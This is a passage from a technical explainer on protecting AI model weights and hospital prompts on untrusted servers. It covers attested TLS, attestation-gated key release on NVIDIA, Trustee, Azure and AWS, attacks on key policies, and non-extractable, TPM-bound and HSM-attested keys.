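| Alibaba Cloud's confidential AI service | A key held by the server node | No | Until the node renews it |
| Apple's Private Cloud Compute | A key that decrypts requests | No | Until the node renews it |
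| TLS+RA | The server's secret number for this connection | No | One session |
| TLSLatch | The server's secret number for this connection | No | One session |

TLSLatch, the researchers' own design, binds evidence to one session without changes to the application or its TLS library. On the server, a program inside the VM watches for the public number that the TLS software sends in step 2 of the handshake, and requests a report containing a hash of it. On the client, a temporary gate lets the opening message through and holds back everything else. The client checks the hash against the public number it received. If they match, the gate lets all data through for the rest of the connection. If they don't, the gate discards the waiting data.

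The binding value here is a public number, but Sardar and colleagues argue that only a shared secret can prevent relaying. Gu, Chen and colleagues reply, in effect, that forwarding the VM's public number does not help an attacker who lacks the secret number behind it. In the toy example, an attacker that forwards the VM's 19 cannot compute the secret 2 because it knows neither 6 nor 15. Their written proof assumes that the approved software reports only numbers generated inside the VM and never reveals the secret ones. The program on the server therefore checks that a number belongs to an active local connection and refuses numbers that a caller supplies. The proof does not cover an attacker who steals the session's secret number or controls an accepted TEE.

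The team tested TLSLatch on a server with Hygon processors, which are Chinese and have their own form of confidential VM. The Linux client ran in a second confidential VM, and the Windows and macOS clients were physical machines. Each request used a new connection.

| Client | Round trip to the server | Time for a 1 KB request | Extra time for 64 MB, compared with plain TLS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linux | 0.26 ms | 6.09 ms | 4.6% |
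| Windows | 1.21 ms | 13.04 ms | 1.7% |
| macOS | 0.58 ms | 10.53 ms | 0.4% |

For the small request, TLSLatch added between 2.89 and 5.84 milliseconds to plain TLS. Most of that time went to the hardware, which took 3.37 milliseconds to produce one report, while checking the report took 0.24. With the round trip lengthened to 100 milliseconds, the added time stayed at about 4 milliseconds because attestation overlaps with the handshake. This weakens the argument that attestation must happen inside the handshake to be fast. TLS+RA, which changes the TLS library, took 6.10 milliseconds on Linux, almost the same as TLSLatch.

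The signing hardware becomes a bottleneck on a busy server. With 64 simultaneous connections, TLSLatch handled 271 requests a second. A variant that attests connections in batches handled 2,894, or 94% of the rate for plain TLS, but it confirmed the oldest connection in each batch more than four seconds later on average. By then the client had already sent its data, so the hospital would learn that a record had gone to the wrong server too late to prevent it.

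The tests included no GPU, and TDX or SEV-SNP hardware may take a different amount of time to sign a report. Requesting a new GPU report for every connection would probably be too slow, since attesting a VM and its GPU together took Schambach and colleagues more than a second. A practical service could attest the GPU at start-up, rely on the measured software to keep using that GPU, and request a new processor report for each connection. The hospital could also spread the attestation delay over many prompts by sending them on one connection, although TLSLatch does not repeat the attestation while the connection stays open.

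In *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, Van Lare (2026), head of engineering at the confidential computing vendor Anjuna, suggests a different order. The verifier first attests each TEE, then gives a shared secret only to those that pass, and the parties build their connection from that secret. Van Lare argues that an impostor cannot authenticate because it never received the secret. This holds for an attacker without a TEE, but one with a stolen attestation key could pass the check and receive the secret. The verifier also has to encrypt the secret to a key identified in the evidence, or a relay could obtain it in transit.

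## Releasing keys only to attested software

The model owner's encrypted weights are on the operator's disks, and the operator's server can produce evidence of what it runs. The decryption key must still reach the approved VM and no one else. A *key broker* is a service that releases a key only after it receives an acceptable attestation result.

### From encrypted weights to the first answer

NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow*, a chapter in its guide to running one company's secret model on another company's servers, describes the order of events. NVIDIA last updated the guide in June 2026.

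The model owner first encrypts the weights on its own machines, usually with *envelope encryption*, which uses two keys. A *data key*, a short random number, encrypts the weights. A *master key*, held by a key service, then encrypts (or "wraps") the data key. The operator stores the encrypted weights beside the wrapped data key but cannot decrypt either.

The data key is necessary because key services handle only small inputs. The Amazon Web Services (AWS) key service accepts at most 6,144 bytes of ciphertext per request, according to Trail of Bits' *A few notes on AWS Nitro Enclaves* (August 2026). That is enough for a wrapped data key but not for the weights of a large model.

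With envelope encryption added, NVIDIA's flow runs as follows:

1. The model owner builds and signs the VM image, encrypts the weights and writes the release policy, which lists the measurements, firmware and GPU states it accepts. It loads the key and the policy into the key service.
2. The operator sets up the firmware, the host's operating system and the GPUs' confidential mode, and launches the image.
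3. The verifier issues a fresh nonce. A program in the VM collects the evidence from the CPU and the GPUs, tied to that nonce.
4. The verifier checks the evidence against its reference values and policy.
5. The key broker confirms the requester's identity and the verifier's result, then sends the key into the VM over a secure channel.
6. Software in the VM decrypts the weights inside protected memory and loads them onto the GPUs.
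7. The inference server starts accepting prompts.

If attestation fails at step 4, the operator has a running VM and encrypted files, but no key. The hospital has not sent anything, because the server starts accepting prompts only at step 7.

The weights can be stored inside the VM image as encrypted files, on separate encrypted storage or on a download server, according to NVIDIA's *CVM Image and Model Lifecycle*. Their location matters much less than where the software runs, because the files are useless without the key. NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary* requires every component that can read unencrypted weights, prompts, answers or intermediate results to be inside the attested boundary. A logging tool on the host that receives copies of the prompts would break this rule, even if the key were released correctly.

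NVIDIA's flow places the key service on the premises where the model runs, so the operator's staff may be close to it. NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations* therefore gives the model owner control of the policy for the model's key, and the customer control of the infrastructure and its availability. If the operator's administrators could edit the key policy, they could add their own software to the approved list, and it would pass every later check without forged evidence. *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads*, from Confidential AI, the company behind the Blackwell benchmark, places the key broker in a confidential VM. That protects the broker's memory from the host, but someone still has to control its policy.

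A buyer can test the arrangement by trying to break it. NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* lists tests that must "fail closed", meaning that a failed check ends in a refusal. The tests include a modified VM image, a GPU outside confidential mode, expired verification data and an administrator's attempt to run a command inside the container. Because the system fails closed, a server that restarts during a key broker outage cannot load the model until the broker returns, though servers that already hold the key can keep running. NVIDIA's *Appendix E. Failure Modes and Acceptance Tests* lists such an outage among the events operators must plan for.

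### Trustee, an open-source key broker

Trustee, the open-source verifier from the Confidential Containers project, also works as a key broker. NVIDIA's *Attestation* describes Trustee's three services. The Key Broker Service receives requests, the Attestation Service checks evidence, and the Reference Value Provider Service stores the expected measurements. A model owner or data owner usually runs Trustee or has someone else run it. The secrets can be stored in Trustee or in an outside key service.

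NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes a two-stage exchange. First, an agent in the VM sends its evidence to the Key Broker Service, which passes it to the Attestation Service and returns a token if the evidence is good. The agent then uses the token to request a specific secret, such as the key to the weights. A component in the VM receives the secret and gives it to the container.

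Each stage has its own policy. The *attestation policy* sets out how to compare the evidence with reference values, and outputs an EAR token with a status such as "affirming". The *resource policy* determines which secrets a VM can receive with a given token. The resource policy deserves the most attention because, according to Confidential Containers' *Policies*, its default releases secrets to any VM whose evidence does not come from the project's test program, and so makes no guarantee about the VM's software. Under this default, the operator could start a genuine confidential VM that contains its own program, request the key to the weights and receive it.

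The policy below, adapted from two of the project's examples, is stricter:

```
package policy
import rego.v1

default allow := false

cpu := input.submods.cpu0

allow if {
    cpu["ear.status"] == "affirming"
    cpu["ear.status.executables"] == 2
}
```

The first condition alone is not enough, because an EAR status can be "affirming" even if nobody checked the program. The second condition adds that check, since a value of 2 for executables in the EAR format means that the machine loaded only approved programs while starting. Both conditions concern the CPU's evidence, so a model owner with weights on GPUs has to add a condition for the GPUs.

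Red Hat, which sells its own build of Trustee, offers two ready-made profiles. Red Hat's *Chapter 3. Configure* recommends the "Restricted" profile for production. The "Permissive" profile, for testing, allows all requests. With both profiles, the list of reference values starts empty, and the customer has to fill it with a separate tool. An engineer who finds that a strict policy refuses everything may be tempted to switch to the permissive profile, which would clear the error by removing the protection.

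Even a strict policy can be too coarse to distinguish workloads on the same machine. Confidential AI runs many pods (groups of containers that Kubernetes starts together) inside one large confidential VM. The launch measurement leaves out containers that start later, so two pods running different programs have the same attestation. A broker that relied on the launch measurement alone would give the key to the weights to any pod on the machine. The broker cannot rely on pod names either, because the operator controls the part of Kubernetes that issues them. Confidential AI therefore identifies the workload by its container image and start-up arguments. A pod with a different image or different arguments can fetch the encrypted weights but not the key.

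### Unlocking a whole disk

A broker can also release the key to a VM's entire disk. This protects files that the launch measurement does not cover, including those the VM writes while it runs. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel® TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (Patidar, Bindra and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Intel and Manifold Labs, describes such a system. Manifold's Targon network pays anonymous owners for the use of their GPU servers. Manifold cannot assume anything about these owners, who keep the servers in their own buildings.

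Each owner receives a separate VM, which Manifold prepares and starts as follows:

1. Manifold copies a standard Ubuntu disk image and encrypts the copy with a random key that no other VM shares.
2. It calculates the TDX measurement that the VM's start-up software should produce, and stores this value with the disk key in the broker.
3. The server's owner downloads the VM and starts it. The disk is still locked, but an agent in the initial ramdisk runs first and requests a TDX quote.
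4. The broker has Intel Trust Authority check the quote and compares the measurement with the stored value. If they match, it releases the disk key in a form that only this agent can decrypt.
5. The agent unlocks the disk, and the operating system starts.

If the owner alters the start-up software, the broker refuses and the disk stays locked.

The owner could also copy the encrypted disk to a second machine and start an unaltered VM there, which would produce the right measurement. To hinder this, the broker records the internet address of the first successful request and refuses requests from any other. Two machines behind one gateway may still look the same to the broker, because an address identifies a place on a network, not a chip. The rule also permanently locks honest owners out of their disks if their VM's address changes.

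The paper's threat model assumes the owner can take and replay disk snapshots, but the listed defence covers only replay on different hardware. An old snapshot replayed on the original machine has the same key and start-up software, so the owner may be able to return a VM to an earlier state unless the software inside detects the change.

The agent's check before unlocking the disk covers the TDX measurements. The GPUs' reports are checked afterwards, before the machine receives any work. A model owner that keeps weights on such a disk should wait for the GPU check before loading them.

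### Azure: exporting a key

Azure Key Vault is Microsoft's key service, and its *secure key release* feature sends a key out of the service into an attested environment. The model owner first creates the key in a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device for storing keys. It must mark the key as exportable and attach a release policy. Microsoft gives the remaining steps for a confidential VM:

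1. The model owner gives the VM's cloud identity permission to perform a single operation on the key, "release".
2. A program in the VM obtains a token from Azure Attestation. The token contains a public key whose private half stays inside the TEE.
3. The program sends this token to Key Vault, along with a credential for the VM's identity.
4. Key Vault compares the token's issuer and claims with the release policy. If they match, it encrypts the exported key with the public key from the token and returns the result.
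5. The VM decrypts the exported key, uses it to unwrap the data key, and decrypts the weights.

Microsoft's example policy is short. Slightly rearranged, and with a placeholder for the address of the attestation service, it reads:

```
{
  "version": "1.0.0",
  "anyOf": [{
    "authority": "<attestation service>",
    "allOf": [
      { "equals": "azure-compliant-cvm",
        "claim": "x-ms-isolation-tee.x-ms-compliance-status" },
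      { "equals": "sevsnpvm",
        "claim": "x-ms-isolation-tee.x-ms-attestation-type" }
    ]
  }]
}
```

The policy releases the key if the named service issued the token, the VM runs under SEV-SNP, and Azure classifies it as a compliant confidential VM. It sets no condition on the inference program, so by itself it ties the key to a type of machine rather than to approved software. The identity permission limits the release to one VM, but an administrator of that VM could install another program and request the key from there.

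Microsoft's *Secure Key Release policy examples for Azure Confidential Computing* gives narrower conditions:

| Condition | What can obtain the key |
|---|---|
| Azure compliance status | Any Azure confidential VM |
| The VM's unique ID | One VM, whatever software it runs |
| HOST_DATA equal to a given hash | A container group that started under one particular list of containers and settings |

Only the HOST_DATA condition identifies the workload, and it does so only if measured software in the VM enforces the list. Microsoft's example therefore also requires a compliance claim about the small VM that runs the containers.

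A policy copied from an example without testing can also refuse a legitimate VM. Some of Microsoft's example policies require the type "sevsnpvm" at the top level of the token, but Microsoft's sample token has "azurevm" there, so these policies would refuse the sample VM. According to Microsoft's *Azure Key Vault secure key release policy grammar*, a missing claim counts as a failed condition, so such mistakes lock the model owner out but don't let an attacker in.

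An Azure Attestation token is valid for eight hours. Key Vault's release policy compares claims only with fixed values, so it can't require a new nonce for each request. An administrator who copies the token gains little, because Key Vault encrypts the released key so that only the attested VM can decrypt it. The larger risk is that the VM changes after attestation. A VM that passes at 9:00 can use its token to obtain the key until 17:00, even if someone breaks into it at noon.

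The model owner may also want a verifier that Microsoft does not run. Microsoft ruled this out in *Secure Key Release feature with AKV and Azure Confidential Computing (ACC)*, but the newer grammar page allows tokens from other attestation servers if they have the expected structure and a signing certificate from DigiCert, a commercial certificate authority.

### AWS: using a key that stays inside

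AWS Key Management Service (KMS) instead keeps the master key inside the service and gives the attested program only the output of operations that use the key. The feature was built around Nitro Enclaves, isolated environments that customers create on virtual machines rented from AWS. AWS's hypervisor measures each enclave when it starts and records the results in platform configuration registers (PCRs), including the hash of the enclave's image in PCR0. AWS also signs and checks the evidence, so the model owner relies on AWS for functions that the chip maker and an outside verifier could otherwise perform.

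An *attested call* to decrypt the data key works as follows, according to AWS:

1. The program in the enclave creates a key pair and obtains a signed attestation document that contains the PCR values and the public key.
2. It sends KMS a Decrypt request with the wrapped data key, and puts the document in a field named `Recipient`.
3. KMS checks the signature on the document and compares the PCR values with the conditions in the master key's policy.
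4. If they match, KMS unwraps the data key, encrypts it with the enclave's public key and returns it in a field named `CiphertextForRecipient`. The field that would normally hold the plaintext is empty.

The condition on PCR0 is part of the master key's policy. This shortened example follows the form of the samples in AWS's *Condition keys for Nitro Enclaves*:

```
{
  "Effect": "Allow",
  "Principal": { "AWS": "arn:aws:iam::<account>:role/inference" },
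  "Action": "kms:Decrypt",
  "Resource": "*",
  "Condition": {
    "StringEqualsIgnoreCase": {
      "kms:RecipientAttestation:PCR0": "<hash of the approved image>"
    }
  }
}
```

The statement lets the role "inference" decrypt with the key only if the request contains a valid attestation document with the right PCR0. A role is an identity in an AWS account that programs and people can use. AWS's `ImageSha384` condition checks the same value as PCR0. For ordinary virtual machines with AWS's security chip, NitroTPM, AWS offers similar conditions on the registers PCR4, PCR7 and PCR12.

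Only five operations accept attestation documents:

| Operation | What the enclave receives |
|---|---|
| Decrypt | The plaintext of a small ciphertext, such as a wrapped data key |
| DeriveSharedSecret | A secret that KMS computes from its own private key and another party's public key |
| GenerateDataKey | A new data key, with a wrapped copy to store |
| GenerateDataKeyPair | A new public and private key, with a wrapped copy of the private key |
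| GenerateRandom | Random bytes |

The list does not include Sign or Encrypt. An inference program might sign its answers so that the hospital can later show where they came from. A KMS key can produce the signature, but its policy can't make Sign depend on PCR0, so any program with an accepted credential could also obtain signatures. The alternative is GenerateDataKeyPair, which does check the software but puts the private signing key in the enclave's memory.

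The two cloud services differ in what the VM holds after a successful request:

| | Azure secure key release | AWS KMS with attestation |
|---|---|---|
| What enters the TEE | The exported key itself | The result of one operation |
| Evidence the service accepts | A token from a verifier | AWS's signed attestation document |
| Greatest age of that evidence | 8 hours | 5 minutes |
| Unwrapping another data key under the same master key | The VM does it alone | The VM must make a new attested request |

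If a model owner wraps the data keys of ten models with the same master key, one release of the master key on Azure lets the VM unwrap all ten. On AWS, the VM has to make ten requests, and the owner can refuse or log each one. The difference is smaller for a single model, because on both platforms the data key ends up in the VM's memory, where the software can use it to decrypt the weights any number of times.

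### How attackers get around the policy

Trail of Bits examined how an enclave that uses AWS KMS can fail even when the cryptography works. The firm distinguishes attackers who can alter stored data and watch traffic from those who can also alter the traffic. In the hospital's case, the operator could alter both the data and the traffic. Most of the failures could also occur with other key services.

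KMS allows a request if any statement in the key's policy allows it and none denies it, so a policy can require attestation in one statement and still admit ordinary roles through another. Trail of Bits shows a policy in which one statement lets an enclave role decrypt only with the right PCR0, and another gives the account's "root" full access. The root statement lets any role in the account use the key if that role's own permissions allow it, though it appears to cover only a single administrator. Such a role can decrypt the wrapped data key from an ordinary laptop without meeting the PCR0 condition.

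AWS creates a policy with this effect for every key whose owner does not supply one. AWS recommends granting fewer permissions, for instance by excluding Decrypt from the broad statement, but that leaves the other operations open. Trail of Bits advises naming one administrator role that has no access to Decrypt, and preferably none to Encrypt or GenerateDataKey, or adding a statement that denies everyone else.

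PCR0 also does not show whose machine the enclave runs on. An attacker with the approved image could start it on their own machine, where side-channel attacks are easier. The defence is to name the exact role that may call KMS and to add a condition on PCR3, which reflects the role of the virtual machine that launched the enclave.

**Swapped ciphertexts.** Suppose the operator stores two versions of the model, each with its own wrapped data key, and the model owner has withdrawn version 1 because it gave dangerous dosage advice. The operator puts version 1's files where version 2's should be. KMS still unwraps the old data key, because the same master key wrapped both data keys, and the hospital receives answers from the withdrawn model.

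An *encryption context* prevents the swap. It is a label, such as "model version 2", that the model owner supplies when wrapping the data key, and KMS can unwrap the key only if the request contains the same label. The program has to take the label from its own measured code, because an operator that supplies both the label and the files can swap both.

The label does not stop an attacker who has permission to call Encrypt or GenerateDataKey on the master key. This attacker can encrypt any weights with a data key and wrap that key with the correct label, and the enclave will then load those weights. Trail of Bits recommends withdrawing these permissions after the initial set-up. A model owner can also put the expected hash of the weights in the measured image, so that the program rejects both the old model and the attacker's.

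The host may also be able to influence which master key the program uses. When the program encrypts the hospital's records before storing them, the host could then direct it to a master key in an account the attacker controls. The program would encrypt the records with a data key wrapped under that master key, and the attacker could have KMS unwrap the data key and read the records. When decrypting, the program can't rely on the ciphertext's reference to its master key, because that reference has no cryptographic protection.

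The defence is to write the master key's full identifier into the enclave's image, where PCR0 covers it. The program should send this identifier with every Decrypt request and compare it with the one in the response. Aliases are risky because the same alias can point to different keys in different accounts or regions. The host supplies the program's AWS credentials, so the program should also ask AWS which role they belong to and compare the answer with a value in its image.

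**Reused attestation documents.** KMS accepts an attestation document for up to five minutes after its creation. It does not check the document's nonce or user data field, and nothing ties the document to the request that carries it. A host that observes one request can therefore attach the document to other requests with different ciphertexts or master keys.

The host can't read KMS's replies, because they are encrypted to the enclave's key, but it can substitute one reply for another. The program might ask for version 2's data key with the right label, while the host sends its own request for version 1 and returns that answer. The host can also forge a reply without KMS, because the attestation document contains the enclave's public key, and anyone who sees that key can use it to encrypt a data key of their own.

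Trail of Bits considers these attacks practically unsolvable without a secure channel. The program in the enclave should open the TLS connection to KMS itself and accept only Amazon's certificate authority, whose certificate should be part of the measured image. The host then can't see the document or change the traffic. A malicious insider at AWS remains a theoretical threat because the connection probably ends before the HSM. AWS's SDK for enclaves attaches the attestation document automatically, but Trail of Bits found flaws in the C library that the host could use to attack the enclave, and recommends other libraries.

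The most difficult case is an administrator who rewrites the key's policy. Suppose the inference program stores the hospital's patient records between sessions, encrypted under a master key in the model owner's account. The hospital attests the program and finds exactly the software it expects. An administrator at the model owner then adds their own role to the key's policy and decrypts the records. The attestation stays valid because the program never changed.

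The program can make this harder by carrying a hash of the approved policy in its image. Before it uses the key, it fetches the current policy from KMS and checks it against that hash. This catches changes made before the check, but the administrator can still change the policy afterward. The policy must therefore also forbid everyone, including administrators, from changing it. AWS treats such a policy as a likely mistake and accepts it only if the caller turns off a safety check.

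A locked policy that names one PCR0 also prevents bug fixes to the program. AWS support staff can still undo the lock by restoring access to a key whose owner is locked out, and Trail of Bits doubts that they would check whether an enclave depends on the policy. The firm suggests public monitoring that alerts users to policy changes, but knows of no public log of KMS policies that an outsider could verify.

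On Azure, the release policy can also be changed by default. Microsoft's sample response marks it `"immutable": false`, and *az keyvault key* lists an `--immutable` option for creating keys. The hospital would need to confirm that the model owner used this option, because an attestation of the inference program does not include the key's settings.

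## Is it enough that a key cannot be copied?

Even if nobody can copy a key, anyone who can request its use can still use it. Checking which software is making the request keeps unapproved software from using the key, but it requires a verifier and a list of approved measurements, and it adds new ways for the service to fail. Whether the owner needs the check depends on who might attack and how much one use of the key exposes.

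### Four arrangements and five attackers

Suppose the inference service signs each answer, so that the hospital can later show that a piece of advice came from the approved model. Anyone who can sign with the private key can issue false medical advice in the model's name. The model owner could keep this key in any of four arrangements:

| Arrangement | Where the key is | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|
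| Ordinary key | In the server's memory, and in a file or secret store when the server is off | Anyone who obtains a copy |
| Non-extractable key | In an HSM or a KMS | Any program with an accepted credential |
| Released key | In a key service, then in the approved program's memory | The approved program, and anyone who takes a copy from it |
| Doubly protected key | In an HSM, a KMS or a security chip | Only software with an approved measurement |

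Azure's secure key release and the NIST prototype both release a key. AWS's attested calls doubly protect the master key, but the data key they return is also a released key, held in the enclave's memory.

The next table shows what five attackers can do with the key in each arrangement.

| Attacker | Ordinary key | Non-extractable key | Released key | Doubly protected key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thief of access credentials | Copies it | Uses it from anywhere | Refused | Refused |
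| Operator who boots altered software | Copies it | Uses it | Refused | Refused |
| Exploit inside approved software | Copies it | Uses it, and may steal the credential | Copies it | Uses it while the exploit runs |
| Key-service administrator | Copies it | Uses it | Changes the policy, then copies it | Changes the policy, then uses it |
| Holder of forged attestation | Gains nothing | Gains nothing | Copies it | Uses it |

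The credential thief has the service's password or access token, perhaps from a leaked configuration file. With an ordinary key, the thief uses the credential to get into the server or secret store and copies the key. The thief cannot copy a non-extractable key, but the KMS cannot distinguish the thief's script from the real service, so it signs whatever the thief submits until somebody revokes the credential. For a released or doubly protected key, the thief also needs evidence of approved software, which a laptop cannot produce.

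The operator might add a few lines to the inference program so that it signs any text. The altered program can read an ordinary key from the disk. It can also use a non-extractable key, because it starts on the same machine with the same credential as the approved program. The other two arrangements block it because its measurement differs. Both depend on a policy that identifies the program, which Microsoft's sample policy does not do.

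An attacker can take over the approved program after launch, for example through a bug in the code that reads prompts. The measurement is still correct, so every attestation check passes. The attacker can copy ordinary and released keys from the program's memory. A non-extractable key cannot be copied, but the attacker can make the program submit signing requests. The attacker can also steal the program's credential and use it to keep signing from another machine after the owner restarts the server. A doubly protected key prevents signing from another machine because the credential is useless without the approved software, so the misuse ends when the attacker loses control of the program.

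The administrator of a secret store can read an ordinary key. Key services try to separate managing a key from using it. According to Google Cloud's *Cloud Key Management Service roles and permissions*, the administrator's role excludes cryptographic operations. But administrators can grant access to keys, according to Google Cloud's *Access control with IAM*, so one of them could let another account sign. Similarly, the administrator of a released key can add a program to the approved list, and that program receives a copy of the key. With a doubly protected key, the added program can use the key but not copy it. If nobody can change the policy, the administrator can't add a program for either a released key or a doubly protected key.

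The last attacker has obtained the signing key of a genuine chip and can sign a report that lists any measurement. The forged report doesn't help against the first two arrangements, because they don't check attestation. A service that releases keys will send this attacker a copy. A service that only performs operations will perform them for the attacker until the owner stops accepting the chip. If the service also requires a credential, an attacker without one fails. The model owner should therefore add attestation to its existing access controls rather than replace them.

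A non-extractable key cannot be copied, and the measurement check stops other software from using it. Neither protection stops an attacker who has compromised the approved software, because the attacker's requests come from the program that the check approved.

### When one use is as good as a copy

An attacker who can use a signing key but not copy it is much less dangerous than one who has a copy, because each use produces only one signature. Preventing copying hardly helps with the master key that protects the weights if the attacker can still use it, because one decryption request returns the data key to a whole model.

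The owner could also keep the data key inside the KMS and send the weights there in pieces to be decrypted. At AWS's limit of 6,144 bytes per request, a 15 GB model would need about 2.4 million requests. The decrypted weights would still end up in the GPU's memory, where the program needs them. So for weights, which software makes the request matters more than whether the master key can leave the KMS.

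TLS keys and answer-signing keys are different. The program never needs to see them, so the owner can keep them out of its reach.

### A key that the program can use but not read

*Why Your RA-TLS Private Key Is the Weakest Link* (Kolga and Albers, June 2026) describes a way to keep a confidential VM's key from being copied. Kolga works on confidential computing at Google, and Albers works at Fr0ntierX, whose Polaris platform contains the open-source implementation. They start from a weakness of RA-TLS, which is that an attacker who steals the TLS key can keep presenting the old evidence from a false server. In their example, the attacker exploits a bug in a library of the proxy that accepts clients' connections and reads the key from the proxy's memory.

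SEV-SNP's memory encryption protects the VM's memory from the operator but not from an exploit running inside the VM. Kolga and Albers cite a principle from Joshua Guttman, Paul Rowe and colleagues that attestation should not depend on secrets a temporary break-in could disclose.

One solution uses SEV-SNP's privilege levels, which the CPU enforces to isolate parts of a VM from each other. A small program called the Secure VM Service Module (SVSM) runs at the most privileged level, VMPL0. The operating system and the proxy run at VMPL2, so even an attacker who fully controls the kernel cannot read VMPL0's memory. The SVSM contains an emulated TPM, which generates the TLS key and gives the proxy only a *handle*, a number that refers to the key. For each handshake, the proxy sends the handle and the data to sign, and the SVSM returns a signature.

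If the SVSM fails to start, the proxy shuts down. Falling back to a key in ordinary memory would keep the service running, but the service's owner would not know the protection was gone.

When the attacker repeats the exploit, the proxy's memory holds only the handle, which does not work on any other machine. Kolga and Albers conclude that the false server cannot complete a handshake. That is true once the attacker loses control of the proxy. Until then, the false server could forward each handshake to the real proxy, which would have the SVSM sign it. The evidence would match the key, and the hospital's checks would pass.

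The post acknowledges that a compromised proxy "can't steal the key, but it can abuse it." It proposes continuous monitoring that would look for unusual behaviour and kernel changes, then cut off access to the key within seconds. The post gives no test results for this, and the monitor may miss an attacker who signs at the proxy's normal pace.

The design comes close to a doubly protected key. A VM with altered software would generate a different key, and its report would show a different measurement. But the design relies on the client to check that measurement, because the SVSM signs for any software in the VM that presents the handle. The owner must also trust the SVSM, since a bug there could expose the key. In June 2026, Google offered the feature as a preview on its SEV-SNP machines.

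### Two hours at 50 signatures a second

The value of a non-extractable key is easiest to see after the attacker has gone. Suppose an attacker controls the signing program for two hours and can obtain 50 signatures a second:

`2 hours × 3,600 seconds × 50 = 360,000 signatures`

This figure is the same whether or not the attacker can copy the key. Being able to copy it matters once the owner restarts the server and removes the attacker.

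| Case | Signatures during the two hours | New signatures afterwards, at the same rate |
|---|---|---|
| Key copied, noticed after 30 days | 360,000 | 129,600,000 |
| Key copied, certificate expires after 24 hours | 360,000 | Up to 4,320,000 |
| Key not copied | 360,000 | 0 |
| Key not copied, limit of one signature a second | 7,200 | 0 |

The first row is an underestimate, because a thief with a copy of the key can sign on as many machines as they like. If monitoring worked as Kolga and Albers hope and stopped the attacker after ten seconds, the total would be 500.

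The zeros cover only new signatures. The 360,000 existing ones remain valid, and whether they are useful later depends on what the attacker signed. A TLS handshake signature covers the client's nonce, so the attacker cannot prepare one today for a client that connects next week. But a medical answer can be signed in advance, so the attacker could spend the two hours signing false answers dated next month, unless the key service adds the time itself.

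One signature can also be enough for an attacker. If the key approves software updates or payments, the attacker needs to use it for only a few seconds, and it doesn't matter whether they could make 360,000 signatures or 129 million.

### Locking a key to a machine's state

The TPM has combined both protections for years. When a program creates a TPM key, it can set attributes that keep the key inside that chip, and it can attach a *policy digest*, a hash of the conditions for using the key. To lock a key to register values, the owner computes this digest from the approved values. The key then works as follows:

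1. A program opens a session with the TPM and asks it to include the registers in the session's conditions.
2. The TPM hashes the current register values into the session's own digest.
3. The program asks the TPM to sign something with the key.
4. The TPM compares the two digests and signs only if they match. It also refuses if a register has changed since step 2.

In the toy example, the approved software leaves the register at 79, so the owner locks the key to 79. On a server with the altered kernel, the register ends at 03, and the TPM does not sign.

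Locking a TPM key to register values has two weaknesses. First, the key has an attribute that lets callers use it with its password alone, and if the owner leaves this on, programs can ignore the policy. Second, the registers describe the machine, not the calling program, so any program on an approved machine that can reach the TPM can use the key. One remedy for the second weakness is for the approved software to use the key during start-up and then extend the register. For example, extending 79 with a component whose digest is 11 gives 54, and the key stays locked until the next restart. This works for a key that unlocks a disk, but not for one that signs answers all day.

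On the operator's server, the hypervisor often gives virtual machines a software TPM. An operator who controls that software can misreport the registers or read the keys. The SVSM's TPM avoids this by running in the VM's protected memory.

*Sealing* protects stored data in a similar way, but gives the secret back to the program. A TPM can hold a small secret and return it only when the registers match. Intel's SGX derives an encryption key for the program inside the TEE:

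`sealing key = derive(secret in the CPU, program's measurement, security version)`

The program encrypts its secret with this key and stores the result on the operator's disk. After a restart, the same program on the same CPU derives the same key and can read the secret. An altered program, or the same program on another CPU, derives a different key. The developer can instead derive the key from the program signer's identity, so that later versions can still read the data.

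Of the four arrangements, a sealed secret falls under released keys, so an attacker who exploits the approved program can copy it. The operator can also restore an older sealed file, which will still decrypt because its key has not changed. If the CPU fails, nobody can read the sealed data, so the owner needs a second way to recover it.

### Proving where a key is

The hospital may want proof that the answer-signing key is non-extractable. An HSM can provide this through *key attestation*, a signed statement about a key it holds. The HSM signs the statement with an attestation key, which its manufacturer has usually certified. Certificate authorities are the main users of key attestation. According to the PKI Consortium, an industry group, they use it to check that a developer's code-signing key is in an approved device. Without key attestation, they have to ship the developer a device or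 require an audit of how the developer created the key.

Each manufacturer has its own format. Fiset, Ounsworth and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence Encoding for Hardware Security Modules*, propose a common one in an IETF draft. A statement can describe the device (for example its firmware version), one or more keys, and the request, including a nonce. Ounsworth, Fiset and colleagues (2025), in *PKIX Key Attestation*, an earlier version of the draft, took most of the key properties from PKCS#11, the standard programming interface for HSMs. Four of them bear on copying:

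| Property | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `extractable` | Whether the key can leave the device, for instance in encrypted form |
| `never-extractable` | Whether the key has been non-extractable since its creation |
| `sensitive` | Whether the device refuses to reveal the key unencrypted |
| `local` | Whether the device generated the key itself |

The hospital should check more than `extractable`. The model owner could generate a key on a laptop, import it into an HSM and mark it non-extractable. The HSM would then correctly report that the key cannot leave, even though a copy remained on the laptop. The `never-extractable` and `local` properties would reveal that the key was imported. The hospital must also require a signature and a nonce, because the format makes both optional.

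Even a correct attestation statement does not establish who can use the key. The draft by Fiset and colleagues does not cover the device's internal authentication and authorisation. The HSM could accept requests from every program that knows a password, and its statement about the key would be just as valid. An attested HSM key is therefore no better than any other non-extractable key against the credential thief or the operator running altered software.

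Key attestation can also cover which programs may use a key. *Key Attestation from Trusted Execution Environments* (Kostiainen, Dmitrienko and colleagues, 2010) describes a system for Symbian phones that does this. A program that creates a key lists the other programs that may use it, identifying each by the hash of its code. A trusted component in the phone's TEE encrypts the private key together with the list and checks the caller against the list before every use. The signed statement sent to an outside server covers both the key and the list. If the key's creator is allowed to change the list later, an old statement is unreliable, so the server sends a nonce and asks for a new statement.

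In one example, a company's employees use a key to log in to its network. The company later issues a program that signs email with the same key, while programs from other companies cannot use it. The system could also let a *family* of programs from one developer use the key, including programs not yet written.

Support for even the simpler kind of attestation varies. The PKI Consortium's table lists it for Google's cloud HSM and Azure's Managed HSM, but not for AWS KMS, AWS CloudHSM or Azure Key Vault. A hospital whose provider uses AWS KMS has to accept AWS's assurance that the keys do not leave the service.

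### Linking a key to its environment

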